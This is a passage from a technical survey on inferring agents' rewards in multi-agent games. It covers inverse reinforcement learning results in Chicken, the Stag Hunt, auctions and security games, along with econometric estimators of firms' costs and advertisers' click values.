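The observed behaviour is also an equilibrium of the learned game, and policies trained on the learned rewards reproduce it with zero regret. But the learned game differs from Chicken. Each driver now has an action that it prefers whatever the other does, and the equilibrium gives both drivers their highest possible reward, so their interests do not conflict. Fu and colleagues call it a cooperative game. It has one equilibrium, while Chicken has three: two in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and one in which each driver goes straight 10 per cent of the time.

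The learned rewards are right about the comparisons that the drivers' behaviour revealed. Driver 1 prefers to swerve when driver 2 goes straight, and driver 2 prefers to go straight when driver 1 swerves. But the rest of the table is wrong. For example, if driver 2 meets someone who never swerves, the learned reward predicts that driver 2 will go straight. The real driver 2 would swerve, because it would lose 10 by going straight and only 1 by swerving.

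Letting the rewards depend on both drivers' actions would not have solved this. The data contain no information about some entries, so any way of filling them in, including the restriction, is a guess.

### New opponents

To describe rewards that remain useful when the opponents change, Fu and colleagues define player-agnostic rationality. A list of learned rewards has this property, up to an error of $\varepsilon$, if for every agent $i$ and every policy $\pi_{-i}$ of the others

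$$\left| \max_{\pi_i} J_{\hat R_i}(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \max_{\pi_i} J_{R_i}(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) \right| < \varepsilon.$$

In Chicken, driver 1's best payoff under its learned reward is 0.255, whatever the opponent does. Under its true reward, its best payoff is 1 against a driver who swerves and −1 against one who goes straight, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be more than 1.255.

The definition compares the best achievable returns rather than the behaviour that achieves them, so it does not quite serve its purpose. Adding 5 to every reward violates the condition for any $\varepsilon$ up to 5, even though nobody's behaviour changes. Swapping the rewards of an agent's two actions reverses the agent's behaviour but satisfies the condition exactly. It would be more useful to require that an agent's best response under the learned reward be nearly optimal under the true reward, whatever the other agents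 do. Driver 2's learned reward fails this test by 9, the difference between crashing and swerving.

Fu and colleagues measured the practical effect in a simulated first-price auction, where the winner pays the highest bid. The four bidders' valuations came from normal distributions with means of 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2. To make the payoffs differentiable, they softened the auction so that a higher bid made winning more likely but not certain. They learned bidder 1's reward from equilibrium play, then lowered the other bidders' mean valuations by 1 each and computed a new equilibrium in which bidder 1 acted on its learned reward.

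One kind of learned reward was a neural network. The other used the auction's rules, under which a bidder's reward is its valuation minus the price if it wins, so only bidder 1's mean valuation had to be learned. The oracle bidder knows its true reward, and the cloned bidder keeps bidding as it did before the change. The table shows bidder 1's average payoff and the standard deviation between runs.

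| | Original opponents | Weaker opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.257 ± 0.005 | 0.464 ± 0.006 |
| Cloning | 0.208 ± 0.055 | 0.386 ± 0.117 |
| Neural reward | 0.223 ± 0.026 | 0.366 ± 0.050 |
| One-parameter valuation | 0.252 ± 0.010 | 0.458 ± 0.003 |

The valuation came within 2 per cent of the oracle in both auctions. The neural reward fell 13 per cent short against the original opponents and 21 per cent short against the weaker ones. This fits Fu and colleagues' explanation that the network learned a reward that worked at the observed equilibrium but not away from it.

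The evidence about cloning is weaker, because the clone was already 19 per cent below the oracle before anything changed and was 17 per cent below afterwards. Its results also varied so much between runs that its small lead over the neural reward means little, particularly as the paper gives the number of runs as ten in one place and five in another. Fu and colleagues attribute the clone's losses to its failure to bid higher against weaker opponents. In a first-price auction, though, weaker competition normally makes lower bids better, because a low bid is then more likely to win.

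The one-parameter reward succeeded because the learner already knew how bidder 1's payoff depends on the other bids. It only had to infer one number from the observed behaviour, and each value of that number leads to different equilibrium behaviour. In separate tests, the estimated mean valuations also approached the true values in second-price auctions and in the generalised second-price auctions that search engines use to sell advertising space.

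### New equilibria

Even when the agents stay the same, an equilibrium computed from the learned rewards may differ from the observed one, and it may not be an equilibrium of the true game.

Suppose both hunters in the Stag Hunt choose stag. The rewards below, from the appendix of *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this behaviour because neither hunter would gain by switching to hare.

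| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under these rewards, it is also an equilibrium for one hunter to go after the stag and the other after a hare. In the true game, the lone stag hunter would catch nothing, and either hunter would do better to switch. The learned rewards remove the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. These changes make the game resemble Chicken instead of a coordination game.

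Freihaut and Ramponi use the Markov game described earlier to show how large the resulting losses can be. Two agents choose $x$ or $y$ once, then stay forever in $s_1$ if both chose $x$, $s_3$ if both chose $y$, or $s_2$ if their choices differed. Both earn 1 per step in $s_1$ and $s_3$ and nothing in $s_2$, plus a first-step bonus if their choices match. The learner observes both agents choosing $x$. The table shows the agents' discounted totals with $\gamma = 0.9$ under the true rewards and under one feasible alternative that Freihaut and Ramponi construct.

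| Choices | True totals | Learned totals |
|---|---|---|
| $x, x$ | 12, 11 | 11, 11 |
| $x, y$ | 0, 0 | 8, 11 |
| $y, x$ | 0, 0 | 11, 8 |
| $y, y$ | 11, 12 | −11, −11 |

Under the learned rewards, the first three rows are all equilibria. If the agents settle on the second or third, they end up in $s_2$ and earn nothing, although either of them could have earned 11 or 12 by choosing differently. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the Nash gap in those two rows is more than 100. It grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the fastest any difference between returns can grow when rewards are bounded. An algorithm that picked one of the three equilibria at random would have an expected Nash gap of at least $2/(3(1-\gamma))$.

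This is their Proposition 3.4. In a related experiment, they inferred rewards from single equilibria of a stag hunt and of this Markov game. The inferred rewards created new equilibria, and agents who played these in the original game could gain by deviating.

Both examples depend on exact ties. In the Stag Hunt table, hunter 2 has to be indifferent between stag and hare when hunter 1 hunts stag, or the observed equilibrium and the new one could not both exist. But a small preference for the observed action would not remove the problem. Suppose instead that the true rewards in $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ give both agents 2, 1 and 0 per step, with no bonus in the first step. Choosing $x$ is then always better, so both agents choose it. The reward in $s_3$ does not appear in the Nash constraints, so a learner could set it to 2. The learned game would then have two strict equilibria, one where both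 agents choose $x$ and one where both choose $y$. If both chose $y$, they would get nothing in the true game, and each could have gained 9 by switching alone.

Proposition 3.4 is stated for any algorithm that returns a feasible, non-constant reward, but its proof gives only one bad reward. An algorithm could instead give each agent a reward of 1 for choosing $x$ in the first step and nothing otherwise. Both choosing $x$ would then be the only equilibrium in the first step, and the Nash gap in the true game would be zero. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest looking for algorithms that make the observed equilibrium the only one. But the learned rewards in Chicken already have this property, and they still gave wrong predictions about new opponents. Making the observed equilibrium unique keeps the Nash gap at zero for the original group of agents but does not reveal what they want.

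### Observing several equilibria

A more direct remedy is to collect evidence about the missing entries. In Chicken, let $g$ be the amount by which driver 1 prefers swerving when driver 2 goes straight, and $h$ the amount by which it prefers going straight when driver 2 swerves. The true values are 9 and 1. The equilibrium that Fu and colleagues used shows only that $g \ge 0$. If the learner also observes the reverse equilibrium, in which driver 2 swerves, it can conclude that $h \ge 0$, which rules out the cooperative game that IESAR found. In the mixed equilibrium driver 2 goes straight one time in ten and driver 1 is indifferent, so

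$$0.1\,g = 0.9\,h.$$

Together, the three equilibria therefore imply that $g$ is nine times $h$. Only the scale of $g$ and $h$ remains unknown, apart from the degenerate case in which both are zero.

Each new equilibrium adds constraints on each driver's reward separately, so the learner can still solve for one driver's reward at a time. But the data would be hard to get, because the same drivers, with the same rewards, would have to play all three equilibria, and the learner would have to know which equilibrium each observation came from.

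Freihaut and Ramponi propose defining the feasible set by all the equilibria of the true game instead of a single one. (The printed definition has a strict inequality, which no reward can satisfy because each equilibrium policy would have to be better than itself.) They acknowledge that the proposal is hard to apply because finding even one equilibrium is hard. The set would also still include at least one misleading reward, the zero reward.

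### Observing the same agent with different opponents

The learner does not need the opponents to be at an equilibrium, as long as the agent of interest responds well to them. If that agent is also noisy in a known way, the softmax inversion from an earlier section turns each opponent into an equation rather than an inequality. Suppose driver 1 responds with noise level $\lambda = 1$ to drivers who go straight with probability $q$. Its average preference for going straight is then

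$$(1-q)\,h - q\,g.$$

Against a driver with $q = 0.5$, driver 1 goes straight 1.8 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a preference of −4. Against a driver with $q = 0.05$, it goes straight 62 per cent of the time, a preference of 0.5. These preferences give two equations, whose only solution is $g = 9$ and $h = 1$. In general, to determine all such comparisons in a one-shot game, the learner needs to see $k$ linearly independent policies from an opponent with $k$ actions.

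Adding 5 to both of driver 1's rewards in the column where driver 2 swerves would not change how driver 1 responds to any opponent. A learner can therefore predict driver 1's behaviour against every possible opponent without knowing whether driver 1 is better off when the other driver swerves. This gap matters to anyone using the rewards to choose an outcome that is good for both drivers.

With several states, a new opponent also changes where an agent's actions lead. In single-agent IRL, identifying a noisy agent's reward requires observing it in at least two environments. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that in a game a second opponent can provide the second environment. Let $\bar P^{(1)}_a$ and $\bar P^{(2)}_a$ be the matrices of transition probabilities that agent 1 faces when it plays $a$ against each of the two opponents, and let $\pi^{(1)}, \pi^{(2)}$ and $V^{(1)}, V^{(2)}$ be its policies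 and values. If its average reward is the same in both cases, the two versions of the inversion formula must agree, so for every action $a$

$$(I - \gamma \bar P^{(1)}_a)V^{(1)} - (I - \gamma \bar P^{(2)}_a)V^{(2)} = \lambda\left(\log \pi^{(2)}(a \mid \cdot) - \log \pi^{(1)}(a \mid \cdot)\right).$$

With 10 states and 5 actions, these are 50 equations for 20 unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward changes the values but not the equations, so the rank of the system is at most $2|S| - 1$, or 19 here. By Theorem 4.1, the learner can recover agent 1's average reward up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum. The theorem also allows the discount factor to differ between the two cases. If the discount factor is the same and both opponents lead agent 1 to the same states with the same probabilities, the rank is at most $|S|$, and the second opponent adds no information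 about the reward.

The assumption that the average reward stays the same is restrictive. It holds if agent 1's reward depends on the state and its own action but not on the opponent's current action. It fails in Chicken, where going straight gives a reward of 1 if the other driver swerves and −10 if they don't.

### Separable rewards

Freihaut and Ramponi also consider a weaker restriction. A reward is separable if it is the sum of a part that depends on the agent's own action and a part that depends on the opponent's:

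$$R_1(s,a_1,a_2) = R_A(s,a_1) + R_B(s,a_2).$$

Suppose the learner observes agent 1 in two environments with different transition rules but the same opponent policy and the same $R_A$ and $R_B$. The average of $R_B$ is then the same in both environments and cancels when we compare them. Under the same rank condition as before, the learner can recover agent 1's average reward up to a constant. This is Proposition 4.3's result for a fixed opponent policy.

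Separability makes this average more informative than usual. The difference in reward between two of agent 1's actions, $R_A(s,a_1) - R_A(s,a_1')$, is the same whatever the opponent does, so a comparison learned against one opponent applies to all of them. But because $R_B$ cancels, the learner finds out nothing about how agent 1 values the opponent's actions. In a Markov game, the learner may need to know this to predict agent 1's behaviour, since agent 1 might choose actions that lead to states where a new opponent does things agent 1 likes.

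The proposition also covers two different opponent policies and requires a matrix of rank $2|S|(|A_2|+1) - 1$ in that case. This is impossible when the opponent has two or more actions. The required rank is then at least $6|S| - 1$, but the matrix has rank at most $3|S|$ because the unknown part $R_B$ enters the equations for each state only through a single average.

Separability is also a strong assumption about the game. In a one-shot game, it means that each agent's best action does not depend on what the other does. This is true when, for example, each agent can give up some of its own reward to increase the other's. Separability rules out Chicken and the Stag Hunt, which are difficult because the best action depends on what the other agent does.

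### When watching is not enough

An observer who has to wait for new opponents may never see an informative one. Bergerault and colleagues instead study a learner that plays the game and can choose its own policy. The learner is the leader in a repeated Stackelberg game, where the leader announces a policy and a follower responds. The leader knows its own reward and tries to learn the follower's. The follower responds noisily, according to a softmax.

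Strategic identifiability requires only that the reward learned for the follower give the leader a good policy, even if it doesn't match the follower's true reward exactly. The measure of success is the Stackelberg sub-optimality, which is how much less the leader earns with the policy that is best under the learned reward than it could have earned if it had known the true one. Errors in the learned reward that never affect the leader's decision do not add to this gap.

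Even this modest goal can be impossible if the leader never changes its policy. In the proof, the leader chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the follower between $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the leader earns 1 whenever the follower plays $b_1$. Suppose the learner only ever sees the leader play $a_1$ with probability $p$. Bergerault and colleagues construct two possible rewards for the follower. If the leader plays $a_1$ with probability $q$, the follower's average preference for $b_1$ is $q - p$ under one reward and $p - q$ under the other. At $q = p$ both are zero, so the follower plays $b_1$ and $b_2$ with equal probability in either case, and the learner cannot determine which reward the follower has, however many observations it collects.

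The leader's best policy is to always play $a_1$ under one of the two rewards and never play it under the other. With $p = 0.5$ and a noise level of 0.25, the follower plays $b_1$ 88 per cent of the time if the leader chooses the right policy and 12 per cent if it chooses the wrong one. If the leader hedges by keeping its old policy, the follower plays $b_1$ half the time, so the leader loses 0.38 compared with the optimum under either reward. Lemma 2 shows more generally that, for every noise level, there is some positive loss that no method can guarantee avoiding with probability above one half if all its data come from one pair of policies.

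In the construction, the follower's rewards are chosen to suit the leader's policy. If the leader tried any other value of $q$, the follower's response would immediately provide evidence for one of the two rewards over the other. The problem is therefore a lack of variety in the data, which a leader can fix by experimenting.

### How to choose informative policies

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with an unknown weight vector $\omega$ of length at most $S$. (If there is one feature for each joint action, this covers every possible reward.) Let $\psi_\mu(b)$ be the list of average features when the leader follows policy $\mu$ and the follower plays $b$. How much one response to $\mu$ reveals about the weights depends on the Fisher information matrix

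$$\mathcal I_\mu(\omega) = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\, \mathrm{Cov}_b\left[\psi_\mu(b)\right],$$

where the covariance is over the follower's random choice of action. A policy is informative if it leaves the follower undecided between actions with very different features. If one action is clearly best, the follower will almost certainly take it, and the leader learns little by watching.

The algorithm begins with a warm-up, in which the leader follows a fixed schedule of policies to get a rough estimate of the weights. After that, each round has three steps:

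1. Add up the information matrices of all the policies used so far, calculated at the current estimate $\hat\omega$, and call the sum $G$.
2. Play the policy $\mu$ that maximises the trace of $G^{-1}\mathcal I_\mu(\hat\omega)$, and observe the follower's response.
3. Update $\hat\omega$ to the weights that make all the observed responses most likely.

The inverse of $G$ is large in directions the leader knows little about, so the rule favours policies that are informative in those directions. In the example above, a leader whose policy has always been to play $a_1$ half the time knows that the follower's preference averages zero over the leader's two actions, but not how the preference differs between them. The rule would push the leader towards playing $a_1$ always or never.

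After $K$ rounds that follow the warm-up, the leader's loss is, with high probability, at most of order

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{d}{\sqrt K},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the leader's reward. This leaves out logarithms and the dependence on $S/\lambda$. To halve the bound, the leader needs about four times as many rounds.

No algorithm can guarantee an expected loss that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{d/K}$. For $d \ge 32$ and $K \ge 4d$, Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which every adaptive method has an expected loss of at least $\tfrac{1}{44} R_{\max}\sqrt{d/K}$ for some follower. One of the leader's $d$ actions makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants, and the leader has to find out which. It can try each action only about $K/d$ times, too few to detect a small enough effect.

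The two bounds scale the same way with $K$ but differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Bergerault and colleagues say that the gap closes for the expected loss, but averaging their high-probability bound does not remove the extra factor, so their argument does not establish this. The constants in the upper bound are also large. With five features, $S/\lambda = 1$ and 95 per cent confidence, it takes about 20 million rounds for the full version of the bound to fall below $2R_{\max}$, the most the leader could lose.

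The guarantee also requires a warm-up whose length grows with $e^{2S/\lambda}$. This factor is about 7 when $S/\lambda = 1$ and about 22,000 when it is 5. A follower with strong preferences and little noise rarely plays its worse actions, so it takes a long time to learn how much worse they are. Bergerault and colleagues note that the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none at all, but the theorem then does not apply.

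### Rangers and poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated wildlife reserve from GUARD, a collection of security games built to be realistic. The leader is a ranger patrol that decides which areas to cover, and the follower is a poacher whose reward the rangers do not know. They compared the active method with two simpler ones. One chose a random patrol policy in every round, and the other chose one at random and kept it. They also included three methods that learn from a fixed expert, so the rangers in the data already play an equilibrium of the true game. In practice, the rangers could hardly do that without knowing the poacher's reward.

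Over 50 runs, the active method roughly matched or beat the best alternative, even though the methods with expert data had an advantage. The closest competitor fitted the same kind of model to the expert data by maximum likelihood. Bergerault and colleagues then gave the rangers new objectives and computed the best patrols using rewards learned from 1,600 poacher actions. They present maps of these patrols for the active method and its closest competitor to illustrate how well the rewards transfer.

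The simulated poacher knows the patrol policy and responds to it by softmax, exactly as the method assumes. Real poachers would have to work out the policy from experience, and might respond slowly or try to mislead the rangers. The algorithm also treats each round as a one-shot game. With several states, the leader would have to steer play towards states where the follower's choices are informative, a problem that Bergerault and colleagues leave open.

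## How do economists use the same split?

Economists infer firms' costs, such as the cost of opening a cement plant, from how firms enter and leave markets, invest and bid. These costs matter to regulators and are hard to read off company accounts. The firms are the agents, and their rewards are profits. Unlike the simulated rangers, who could choose patrols that made the poacher's behaviour informative, economists usually have to work with records of what firms did. Their methods grew out of econometrics rather than IRL, but they also rely on the fact that once we know how a firm's rivals behave, the firm faces a single-agent problem.

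### One decision-maker

*Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) developed the basic idea for one agent. The standard approach at the time was to guess the agent's rewards, solve its decision problem backwards from the last period, compare the predicted choices with the observed ones, and repeat with a better guess. Hotz and Miller started from the observed choices instead.

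Economists assume that each action comes with a random shock to its reward, which the agent sees and the researcher does not. If the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks, the probabilities of the actions determine the differences between the actions' values. For one common distribution, the calculation is the same as for noisy agents with $\lambda = 1$.

The interpretation differs, though, because a noisy agent in a quantal response equilibrium may simply make mistakes, while Hotz and Miller's agent always chooses optimally, sometimes for reasons the researcher cannot see. The shocks are part of the agent's reward, so the value of its future includes the benefit of being able to respond to them.

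Their main example is a couple deciding when to be sterilised. Sterilisation is irreversible, so no further choices follow and its value is easy to write down. The value of waiting is harder to write down because it depends on every later decision. But if couples in a given position next period choose sterilisation with probability $p$, then having the choice at that point is worth $-\ln p$ more, on average, than having to be sterilised. With $p = 0.2$, the difference is about 1.6. The researcher can estimate $p$ from the data without solving for the couple's later decisions.

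### Several firms

With several firms, solving the model for every guess means computing equilibria, and even storing the solution can be impossible. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a survey of the field, give the example of ten firms that can each have one of 20 quality levels, which makes more than 10 trillion states. Economists avoid the problem by working in two steps:

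1. Estimate every firm's policy and the transition rule from the records.
2. Hold the rivals' estimated policies fixed and look for rewards that make each firm's own policy optimal.

Aguirregabiria and colleagues write that this made it possible to estimate games much more complex than those that economists can usually solve.

In *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (2007), Bajari, Benkard and Levin extended the approach to continuous decisions such as how much to invest. They assume that a firm with a higher shock invests more, so a firm whose shock is at the 90th percentile invests the amount at the 90th percentile of observed investments in the same state. The distribution of investments therefore gives the firm's policy if all the data come from one equilibrium.

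### The inequality estimator

In the second step, Bajari and colleagues simulate the industry many times with the estimated policies and add up each firm's discounted profits. They then change one firm's policy, for example by making it invest slightly more, and simulate again with the rivals' policies unchanged. Under the true rewards, the firm's original policy should do at least as well as the changed one.

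In their test case, firms invest to improve their products and can leave the market in return for a scrap value. Prices and sales reveal what firms earn from customers, so the unknowns are the cost $\xi$ of a unit of investment, the scrap value $\phi$ and the cost of entry. For a firm already in the market, the value is

$$V_i = W_i^1 - \xi\, W_i^2 + \phi\, W_i^3,$$

where $W_i^1$ is the discounted total of market profits, $W_i^2$ is the discounted total of investment, and $W_i^3$ is the expected discount on the scrap value. None of the $W$ terms depends on $\xi$ or $\phi$, so one round of simulation is enough for all guesses.

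Suppose a policy with one more unit of discounted investment raises market profits by 0.9, a policy with one unit less lowers them by 1.2, and neither affects exit. The firm chose neither policy, so $\xi$ must lie between 0.9 and 1.2.

Unlike the Nash constraints in earlier sections, these inequalities include a known term, the market profits. Because the profits are in dollars, they fix the scale of the other rewards and rule out the zero reward.

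Let $g_k(\theta)$ be the firm's loss from the $k$-th alternative policy when the unknown parameters are $\theta$. Errors in the first step mean that some inequalities may fail even at the true parameters, so Bajari and colleagues minimise the average squared violation:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K \left(\min\{g_k(\theta),\,0\}\right)^2.$$

Like the total regret that Goktas and colleagues minimise, this sum would split into one problem per firm if every firm had its own parameters. In the test case, however, all firms share the same $\xi$ and $\phi$. This lets the researcher pool scarce data, but the second step no longer splits. The remaining computational advantage is that nobody has to find an equilibrium.

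### How accurate are the estimates?

Bajari and colleagues simulated an industry with at most three active firms and estimated its costs from 500 artificial data sets of each length. They compared the inequality estimator with one that matches moments, such as the average rates of investment, entry and exit that the model predicts. The table gives the mean estimates and their standard deviations across data sets. Entry costs varied uniformly between the two limits shown.

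| | True value | Inequalities, 100 periods | Inequalities, 400 periods | Moments, 100 periods | Moments, 400 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment cost | 1 | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 1.01 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 |
| Scrap value | 6 | 5.43 ± 0.81 | 5.38 ± 0.42 | 6.02 ± 0.34 | 6.09 ± 0.18 |
| Lowest entry cost | 7 | 6.38 ± 1.42 | 6.21 ± 1.00 | 6.86 ± 2.34 | 7.04 ± 1.01 |
| Highest entry cost | 11 | 11.4 ± 1.14 | 11.2 ± 0.67 | 11.1 ± 1.83 | 11.1 ± 0.65 |

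Both methods estimate the investment cost well, but the inequality estimator's scrap values are about 10 per cent too low on average. In these results, four times as much data narrows the spread of the estimates without bringing their mean any closer to the true value of 6, although Bajari and colleagues call the bias slight and say that more data reduce it. The bias disappears when they use the true policies in the second step, so it comes from errors in the first. Entry and exit policies are hard to estimate because a data set of 100 periods typically contains only about 25 entries and exits, compared with about 250 investment decisions. The moment method cancels some of the errors by averaging over many states.

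In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation*, Ryan (2012) used the two-step estimator to study how amendments to the US Clean Air Act affected the Portland cement industry. He found that the amendments raised the sunk cost of entering the market and reduced product market surplus by between $810 million and $3.2 billion. An analysis that ignored entry and investment would have missed the harm to consumers and got the sign of the effect on existing firms wrong.

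Studies like this need more than the rewards, because the researcher also has to work out how firms would behave under different rules. Hotz and Miller warn that this generally means solving for the new optimal behaviour, unless the data already include an agent who behaves as the first one would under the new rules. With several firms, the researcher has to find a new equilibrium, and that problem does not split into a separate one for each firm. Some of the necessary rewards may also be missing, as with the guard who never had to fine anyone. Bajari and colleagues point out that the data may not reveal what firms would earn in a price war that never happens because the threat of it deters them.

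### Repeating the two steps

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, use likelihood instead of inequalities. They interpret the rivals' choice probabilities as a firm's beliefs about what its rivals will do. Given these beliefs, the firm plays a "game against nature" and has a unique best response. In the second step, they choose the rewards under which the best responses make the observed actions most likely.

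In one of their examples, shops decide each year whether to operate in a small town. A shop that is open earns

$$\theta_R\, \frac{S}{(2+m)^2} - \theta_{F,i} - \theta_E \times [\text{new entrant}]$$

plus a private shock, where $S$ is the size of the market, $m$ is the number of rivals that are open, $\theta_{F,i}$ is the shop's running cost and $\theta_E$ is the cost of entry. If a shop has one potential rival that opens half the time, its expected market profit is $\theta_R S$ times the average of 1/4 and 1/9. The researcher can compute all such averages from the first step, and the second step is then an ordinary probit regression, a standard model of yes-or-no choices.

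The formula also gives the shop's profit for numbers of rivals the shop never faces, much as the auction's rules did for the bidder in Fu and colleagues' test. If the model of competition is wrong, these extrapolated profits will be wrong too.

Like Bajari and colleagues, Aguirregabiria and Mira find that imprecise policy estimates can seriously bias the results in small samples. They therefore use the estimated rewards to calculate new choice probabilities, estimate the rewards again with these, and repeat. This brings back some of the coupling that the two-step method avoids, because firm 1's new choice probabilities depend on its estimated rewards and become part of firm 2's problem in the next round.

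Repetition can also move the estimates away from the true values. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, a comment with the same title as the original paper, give an example in which the repeated estimator may not converge to them even with unlimited data. The reason they give is that repeated best responses do not lead to every equilibrium. The noisy Stag Hunt with $\lambda = 0.25$ illustrates this, even with the true rewards held fixed. In one of its equilibria, both hunters choose stag half the time. If the first estimate is 51 per cent, the best response is 52 per cent, the response to that is 54 per cent, and the process ends at the 98 per cent equilibrium.

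### Variables that affect only the rivals

Unless the researcher assumes a formula for profits, a firm's policy leaves too many rewards undetermined. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2008), in *Asymptotic least squares estimators for dynamic games*, derive the system of equations that an equilibrium must satisfy and use it to determine when a researcher can identify the rewards. As with noisy agents, the system has fewer equations than unknown rewards, so the researcher has to make up the difference with restrictions on the rewards.

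Bajari and colleagues note that results of this kind require variables that affect the profits of some firms but not others. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction. In the shop example, a rival that was open last year does not have to pay the entry cost again, so it is more likely to open this year. But shop 1's earnings this year depend only on whether the rival is open now. The rival's status last year therefore changes its behaviour without changing shop 1's reward, so shop 1 in effect faces two different opponents.

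Leave future profits aside, and let $M$ be what shop 1 earns from opening alone and $D$ what it earns if the rival opens too, with nothing for staying closed. Suppose that the rival opens 80 per cent of the time if it was open last year and 20 per cent otherwise, and that shop 1 opens 40 and 80 per cent of the time in the two cases. With the logit formula and $\lambda = 1$,

$$\begin{aligned} 0.2M + 0.8D &= \ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.4, \\ 0.8M + 0.2D &= \ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.4. \end{aligned}$$

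The solution is about $M = 2$ and $D = -1$, so competition costs the shop about 3. Either equation alone would have allowed any value for this cost. With three rivals there are $2^3 = 8$ combinations of their actions, so the researcher would need eight independent equations.

When the future matters, the rival's past also affects what shop 1 can expect later. The researcher can account for this using the transition rule and the estimated policies, but another ambiguity remains no matter how much the rivals vary. Suppose a firm pays to enter, starts operating a period later and receives a scrap value when it leaves, with a discount factor of 0.9. The firm will behave the same if its entry cost falls by 9, its running cost rises by 1 per period and its scrap value falls by 10. This is potential shaping, with a potential of 10 for being in the market.

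The entry cost minus the discounted scrap value stays the same under this change, so one can learn from the data how much of the entry cost a firm cannot recover, but not the entry cost and scrap value separately. Aguirregabiria and Mira deal with a related ambiguity by setting the value of a shop's best outside opportunity to zero, so the running cost in their model includes what the owner could have earned elsewhere. In the test case of Bajari and colleagues, the scrap value can be determined because firms have no fixed running cost.

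### What firms know about each other

The two-step method depends on what the firms know that the researcher does not. In the standard model, each firm's shock is private and independent of the others, so a rival can predict the firm's action only from the publicly known state, just like a researcher who observes that state. Aguirregabiria and colleagues accordingly define choice probabilities as describing a firm's expected behaviour from the point of view of its rivals or the researcher. The researcher can therefore use the frequencies estimated in the first step as the firms' beliefs in the second.

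Now suppose that the shops know whether demand in a town is strong or weak, but the researcher doesn't. The table shows what shop 1 earns from opening. Competition lowers these earnings by 2 in either kind of town.

| | Alone | With the rival | Rival opens | Shop 1 opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 3 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Weak demand | −1 | −3 | 20% | 20% |

If the two kinds of town are equally common, the rival opens half the time overall, but shop 1 never faces a rival that opens with probability one half. A researcher who puts this average into shop 1's induced MDP is therefore solving a different problem from the one shop 1 faces.

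The exclusion restriction can make matters worse. Rivals that were open last year are more likely to be in towns with strong demand. In the extreme case where all of them are, and none of the others, the researcher would attribute the difference between the towns to the rival's behaviour and solve

$$0.2M + 0.8D = 1.4, \qquad 0.8M + 0.2D = -1.4.$$

The answer is $M = -2.3$ and $D = 2.3$, so the researcher would conclude that shop 1 gains 4.7 from having a competitor.

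The split also fails when a firm's rivals can see a shock that affects only that firm. If shop 1 finds a cheap site and its rival hears about it and stays away, the rival's action depends on the part of shop 1's reward that the researcher cannot see. The rival's average policy then no longer describes what shop 1 expected when it decided to open, and the probability that shop 1 opens alone depends on both shops' rewards. As a result, the researcher can no longer infer one shop's reward while holding the other's estimated policy fixed.

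In both cases, the split would hold again if the researcher could observe the missing information and include it in the state. Sometimes that is possible. Bajari and colleagues suggest recovering hidden product quality from demand data before estimating the policies. If the hidden factor is a permanent feature of each market and the records are long enough, the researcher can also estimate separate policies for each market and pool only the inequalities.

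The data may also show signs of a problem. If shocks are private and independent, the shops' actions should be independent once we know the state. In the example with hidden demand, each shop opens in half the towns, so both should open in 25 per cent of them, but both open in 34 per cent. This correlation would not show that hidden demand was responsible, because pooling data from several equilibria can also produce it.

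### Bidders who are still learning

Advertisers who bid for space next to search results face new competitors and changing demand all the time, so they may never reach an equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replace the equilibrium assumption with the weaker assumption that no single fixed bid would have earned an advertiser much more on average than the bids it made. Many learning algorithms achieve this, and the researcher doesn't need to know which one an advertiser uses.

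The only unknown for each advertiser is $v$, the value of a click, which they assume stays the same over time. For an alternative bid $b'$, let $\Delta P(b')$ be the change in the average number of clicks and $\Delta C(b')$ the change in the average cost, with everyone else's bids as they were. An advertiser with average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } b'.$$

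Suppose a higher bid would have brought 10 more clicks a day for an extra $15, and a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks a day and saved $12. If the bidder has no regret, a click must be worth between $1.20 and $1.50 to them. If we allow regret of up to $1 a day, the range widens to between $1.10 and $1.60.

Each inequality contains only one advertiser's value, so the problem again splits into a separate problem for each advertiser. The researcher doesn't have to estimate the rivals' policies, because their actual bids and the auction's rules are enough to calculate what another bid would have achieved. The inequalities hold even if the rivals change their behaviour over time, react to the same events or bid irrationally.

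*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) gets a single number instead of a range by trying every whole number from 1 to 60 as a bidder's value and taking the one that minimises that bidder's regret.

The weaker assumption requires little extra data. Nekipelov and colleagues show that, under mild smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated set of values and regret levels shrinks at a rate of $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of sampled auctions. The rate for methods that assume an equilibrium is $N^{-1/3}$, which is only slightly faster.

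They applied the method to Microsoft's search advertising auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 per cent below their inferred value. Each advertiser had some listings with almost no regret, as if it had already found its best bid. Most listings had regret well above zero, which they interpreted as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. The method assumes that the value of a click stays constant, so the regret could also mean that this value changed during the period.

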